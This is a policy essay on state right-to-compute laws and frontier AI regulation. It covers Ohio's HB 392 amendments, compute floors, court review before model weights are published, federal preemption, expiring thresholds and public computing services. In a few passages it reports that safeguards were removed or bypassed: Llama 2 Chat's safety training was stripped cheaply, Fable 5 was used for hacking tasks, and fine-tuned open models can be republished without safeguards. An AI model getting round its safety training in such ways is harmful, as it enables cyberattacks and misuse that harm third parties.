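### What the advocates asked for in Ohio

Supporters of Ohio's right-to-compute bill, HB 392, have asked for changes that would narrow the government's exceptions. In the Abundance Institute's *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), Taylor Barkley urged a House committee to copy Montana's definition of a compelling interest, which requires that no less restrictive means would work. He feared that a looser definition would let regulators justify wide restrictions "in the name of safety or convenience". He also suggested a procedure for disputing violations.

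The Reason Foundation objected to the bill's clauses on nuisance and AI-generated content. It warned that towns might turn against data centres after they were built and raise their energy rates. It later gave a similar warning in New Hampshire.

The committee gave the advocates part of what they wanted. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2026) records amendments by Representative Heidi Workman that limit compelling interests to those "in protecting the public", as Montana does. The amendments also let local governments remedy nuisances but no longer prevent them. But the committee kept the bill's weaker wording on burdens, left the content clause unchanged and added no dispute procedure. It also widened the nuisance clause from data centres to all "computational resource" infrastructure.

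The committee also eased the duty on infrastructure operators by letting them choose whether their risk policies conform to the federal framework or another recognised standard. The bill introduced in the Ohio General Assembly had required both.

None of this allows for frontier safety rules. But Barkley objects to vague exceptions, and a frontier exception doesn't have to be vague.

### Naming catastrophe as a compelling interest

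A legislature could add preventing catastrophic AI risk to the list of compelling interests, using the FRONTIER Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) favours a clear line of this kind in federal law and would make the government go to a judge before shutting a model down. So at least one prominent critic of heavy regulation could accept such a definition.

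In Montana the amendment would change little, because the list of government interests is open and a court would probably accept preventing mass casualties as one anyway. It would matter more in Ohio, whose list looks closed. Supporters of oversight would no longer have to argue that the interest counts. Supporters of the right would give up an argument they'd probably lose in court, but would gain a numerical limit on what an official can call a catastrophe.

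The clause could be too easy to invoke. An official can link almost any capable model to a bioweapon through enough hypothetical steps, so the law should require a written finding that names the model or class of models and explains how the harm would happen.

It could also be useless, since the state would still have to show that its rule is demonstrably necessary, and developers hold most of the evidence. In ordinary lawsuits, when one side destroys relevant evidence, a judge can sometimes let the jury assume that the evidence would have hurt that side. A legislature could write a similar clause for developers that refuse to hand over their test records.

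### A protected floor

A compute floor would protect small users more strongly than Montana's Act does, and large users less. A state could declare, for example, that nobody who uses fewer than 10^24 operations to train a model owes any duty because of the amount of computing they own or use. Cities and agencies couldn't override this exemption by proving a compelling interest. Above the floor, courts would review rules on training under the ordinary test, which is easier for the government to meet than strict scrutiny. Supporters of the right would give up strict scrutiny for industrial training runs in exchange for near-absolute protection for home machines.

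The exemption can't cover everything a small computer does. A modest model on one machine could operate the gates of a dam, and Montana's duty to write a risk policy should still apply to it. Laws on fraud and deepfakes should still apply too. The floor therefore has to remove only the duties based on computing power, leaving in place those based on how somebody uses it.

Choosing where to put the floor is harder. A run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million, which is far beyond a household's means but within a university's. Raising the floor to 10^25 would exempt nearly all universities, but it would also have exempted the developer of Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2026.

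Any numerical threshold will go out of date as training gets cheaper. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, and note that federal law already requires a review of the list of dangerous pathogens every two years. Ohio is considering a bill, HB 650, to create a commission on frontier technologies, which could do these reviews. Thierer (2026), in *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392*, backs both bills and wants the commission to look for gaps in existing law, but doesn't propose that it set thresholds.

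Who may lower the floor matters more than how often anyone reviews it. Owners will want officials to be able to raise it but not lower it, while safety advocates will want it lowered if small training runs become dangerous. One compromise would let an agency raise the floor on its own but allow only the legislature to lower it, after published tests had found a specific dangerous ability in a model trained below it. A later legislature could ignore the requirement for tests, but cities and agencies couldn't.

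The floor may end up protecting something dangerous. Sastry and colleagues admit that if controls cover only AI chips, risky abilities will increasingly be achievable on "ungovernable" hardware. Like Pilz and colleagues, they propose building defences early. If the defences come late, legislators will face pressure to lower the floor just when people have come to rely on it.

### Duties on developers and on release

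A law could leave people free to buy, own and rent chips, and instead put duties on training a very large model and on giving other people access to it. The training duties could be the safety plans, incident reports and audits that states already require or soon will. Publishing a model's weights deserves its own rule because nobody can take them back.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), after a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Court held that a censor must act within a short, fixed time, and that to stop a film it must go to court and prove its case to a judge, who must rule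 promptly.

Applied to weights, the procedure might work like this:

1. A developer that wants to publish the weights of a model trained above 10^26 operations sends its safety test results to the regulator 30 days beforehand.
2. If the regulator does nothing, the developer publishes.
3. If the regulator objects, it has to persuade a judge that publication would create a catastrophic risk.

The regulator can examine the model before the developer takes an irreversible step, and it must give the developer a hearing and decide by a deadline. Open-weight developers lose a month, which matters when the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

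Many supporters of the right would still say the law targets the wrong people. The Reason Foundation wants it to punish whoever misuses a model. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026), of the Abundance Institute, objects to state laws that make AI developers answer for harm by third parties, but he doesn't want to exempt developers from general tort law. A duty to test a model and protect its weights concerns the developer's own conduct, so it should be easier for him to accept than liability for what every customer does.

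The training duties have to start before release to cover internal models such as the Hugging Face prototype. Neither kind of duty applies to a model that a Chinese company publishes from China.

The tests would also have to measure what a model can do without its safeguards. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200.

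### Federal rules for the frontier and a state right for everyone else

At a panel on AI regulation, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, suggested that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while the states keep authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A state that accepted this division of authority could also adopt a right to compute, because the right would mostly restrain its own cities and agencies.

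Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, thinks a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state AI laws. Frontier developers would then answer to one regulator instead of fifty. According to Chilson, the White House's March 2026 framework would replace those laws but let states keep their general laws, their control over zoning for AI infrastructure and control over their own use of AI.

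Supporters of oversight would have to give up existing state laws before knowing whether the federal law works. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told Gizmodo that the bill by Obernolte and Trahan "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Some conservatives also dislike federal preemption of state laws. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

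Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one way to limit that risk. The draft, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, would preempt state laws for three years. The states could then regulate again unless Congress renewed the preemption. Fiefia thinks even that is too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts set aside only the state rules that directly conflict with federal law.

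Federal oversight can also go wrong in the way supporters of the right to compute fear most. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes how export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back worldwide after nineteen days.

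The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it for hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred security leaders agreed. A judge would have wanted to know whether Anthropic was right, but the government had no public criteria or process. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to write a lasting procedure.

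The FRONTIER Act would provide one, though it lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 45 days before a final order. A compromise with Londono's position would let the Secretary suspend a model alone for three days and require a judge's approval after that. Judges already approve urgent search warrants within hours, so this need not delay the response to a real emergency.

### Thresholds that expire

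Giving early rules an end date is a simple remedy for Chinault's worry that they "calcify". A threshold of 10^26 operations could lapse after three years unless the legislature renewed or changed it. Supporters would then have to show periodically that the rule still works, and opponents would not have to organise a repeal.

California has chosen a gentler method. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise, from 2027, on redefining the law's scope, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. If legislators don't act on the advice, the current threshold stays. LawAI defends thresholds as a normal way to keep rules proportionate, but agrees that specific values will need updating.

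An end date can remove a good rule without anyone deciding that it is no longer needed. In July 2023 the US let lapse a federal programme that required chemical plants to protect dangerous stocks from terrorists. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator blocked quick passage in the Senate.

The law should therefore specify what happens if legislators do nothing. The heavier duties, such as audits and the 30-day wait before publishing weights, could lapse, while developers would still have to declare large training runs and report serious incidents. This would relieve companies of most of the burden and leave the government with enough information to judge whether letting the rule lapse had been a mistake.

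### Four users under one combined rule

Suppose a state and Congress adopted these ideas together:

- Training below 10^24 operations carries no duty based on computing power.
- From 10^24 to 10^26, a developer files a short, confidential declaration but needs nobody's permission.
- Above 10^26, federal safety plans, incident reports, audits and security standards apply, along with the 30-day notice before publishing weights.
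- A developer counts the operations on every machine it uses, but not the operations somebody else spent on a model it adapts.
- The state's right to compute protects everyone from city and agency rules, except that above the floor it gives way to federal frontier law.

Using the earlier assumption of 1.26 × 10^22 useful operations per H100 chip per year, the rule would treat four users as follows.

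| User | Training compute | What the user owes |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with one H100 | 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year | Nothing |
| University with 300 H100s | 3.8 × 10^24 a year | A declaration if one model passes 10^24 |
| Start-up adapting Kimi K2.5 | About 6 × 10^22 for the adaptation | Nothing |
| Laboratory training a new frontier model | More than 10^26, or about 8,000 chip-years | All the federal duties |

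The hobbyist would need about 80 years to reach the floor with today's methods. Nobody could inspect the machine without the usual legal grounds, such as a warrant. Supporters of oversight would have to accept that the hobbyist could also download a strong model and remove its safeguards without breaking this rule, and would be liable only for what they then did with it, such as breaking into someone's computer.

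The university would reach the floor if its whole cluster worked on one model for a little over three months. Most academic projects are much smaller. The same cluster would need more than 26 years to reach 10^26, so the university would never have to hire an auditor. It might reasonably worry about rivals reading its research plans, so the declaration should be confidential.

The start-up benefits most from the rule on counting operations, which excludes those used by the original developer. If they were included, an afternoon spent fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 operations would make the start-up a frontier developer. But the exemption would also cover a start-up that removed a model's safeguards and published the result. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because removing safeguards takes so little compute. The better protection is to require the original developer to test the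 model without safeguards before publishing it, so that most of the modified version's risks are already known.

The laboratory keeps its chips and has no new duties when it uses them for anything other than frontier models. It can't publish a frontier model immediately, and outsiders will read its records. In return, it gets one set of rules, a written procedure for emergencies and protection from a city council that wants to ban its training run.

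### Public computers with conditions

None of these rules helps people who can't afford chips. A public computing service would help them. Because the government would own the machines, it could set conditions on their use without restricting anyone's private property.

California's SB 53 provides for a state cloud computing service called CalCompute. According to the bill's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, CalCompute would fully own and host its platform, have staff to run it and train users, and be part of the University of California if possible. A consortium must design the service and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027.

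According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the service, the state can't form the 14-member consortium until the legislature funds it. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* listed the report as due but showed no filing. It is unclear whether the 2026–27 state budget included any money for CalCompute.

The federal counterpart is the National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers computing time, data and models, some of them donated by companies. In 2023, a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025, the foundation began looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre, but the programme's funding and status in 2026 are unclear.

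Access of this kind is fairly easy to combine with oversight. Researchers would apply with a description of their project, receive a fixed amount of compute, and agree to test a powerful model before publishing its weights. Manifund's *CalCompute framework report research funding*, a proposal for research on CalCompute, raises the questions of who should be allowed to use it, how to prevent malicious use, and how to keep a small group from gaining control of it.

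Conditions on the use of public computers should apply only to work done on those computers. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal AIDS money adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it governed what the groups professed outside the federal programme. A state that demanded control over everything a researcher published, including work done on private computers, would invite a similar challenge.

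A right-to-compute law could also unintentionally limit how public bodies manage their own computers. Ohio's bill bars agencies from restricting "any person's lawful use" of a computational resource, which, read literally, could cover a public university's limit on computer time. The committee's new exception lets agencies govern their employees' use of AI, but it doesn't cover students or outside researchers who use agency machines. One sentence excluding the government's own computers would fix this.

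Public compute would probably help research more than competition at the frontier. Renting 1,000 H100s would cost about $17.5 million a year, and in that year they could finish only one run of 10^25 operations. The same machines could instead support hundreds of smaller projects, including tests of models that companies have already published.

### Conflicts that drafting can't remove

Even a carefully written cap on private ownership conflicts with the right. The university above has almost 19 times as many H100s as MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. A compromise at 150 chips would satisfy neither MIRI nor supporters of the right, who oppose any government limit on lawful ownership. A protected floor is a mistake if small clusters will become dangerous, as MIRI claims, but otherwise the cap takes away a great deal of freedom for very little safety.

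Monitoring inside chips raises a different problem, because the university and the frontier laboratory buy the same chips. A monitoring device built into every H100-class chip would affect both, regardless of any legal floor. If the university could switch it off, so could the laboratory. Sastry and colleagues hope for technology that would tell a regulator only whether a computation followed the rules, perhaps in a single bit. That would greatly reduce the intrusion, but it would not satisfy an owner who objects to any government-required monitor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also finds that policies relying on hardware controls tend to assume the controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

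A constitutional right to compute with no exception for frontier risk would bind the state legislature itself. New Hampshire's failed amendment, CACR 6, provided that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". Its next sentence barred only restrictions that "unreasonably burden" the right, so a court might still have allowed some safety rules. The Second Amendment also contains the phrase "shall not be infringed", but the Supreme Court upheld a ban on gun possession by people under certain domestic-violence orders in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024).

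A legislature could propose an amendment with an explicit exception for catastrophic risk, defined by the harm rather than by a compute threshold that would go out of date. But people who want a constitutional right usually want it because they don't trust future legislatures to decide which dangers are real, and an exception would let legislatures decide. Without an exception, a state that found a dangerous training run under way might have to wait for the federal government to act, or for its own voters to amend the constitution again.
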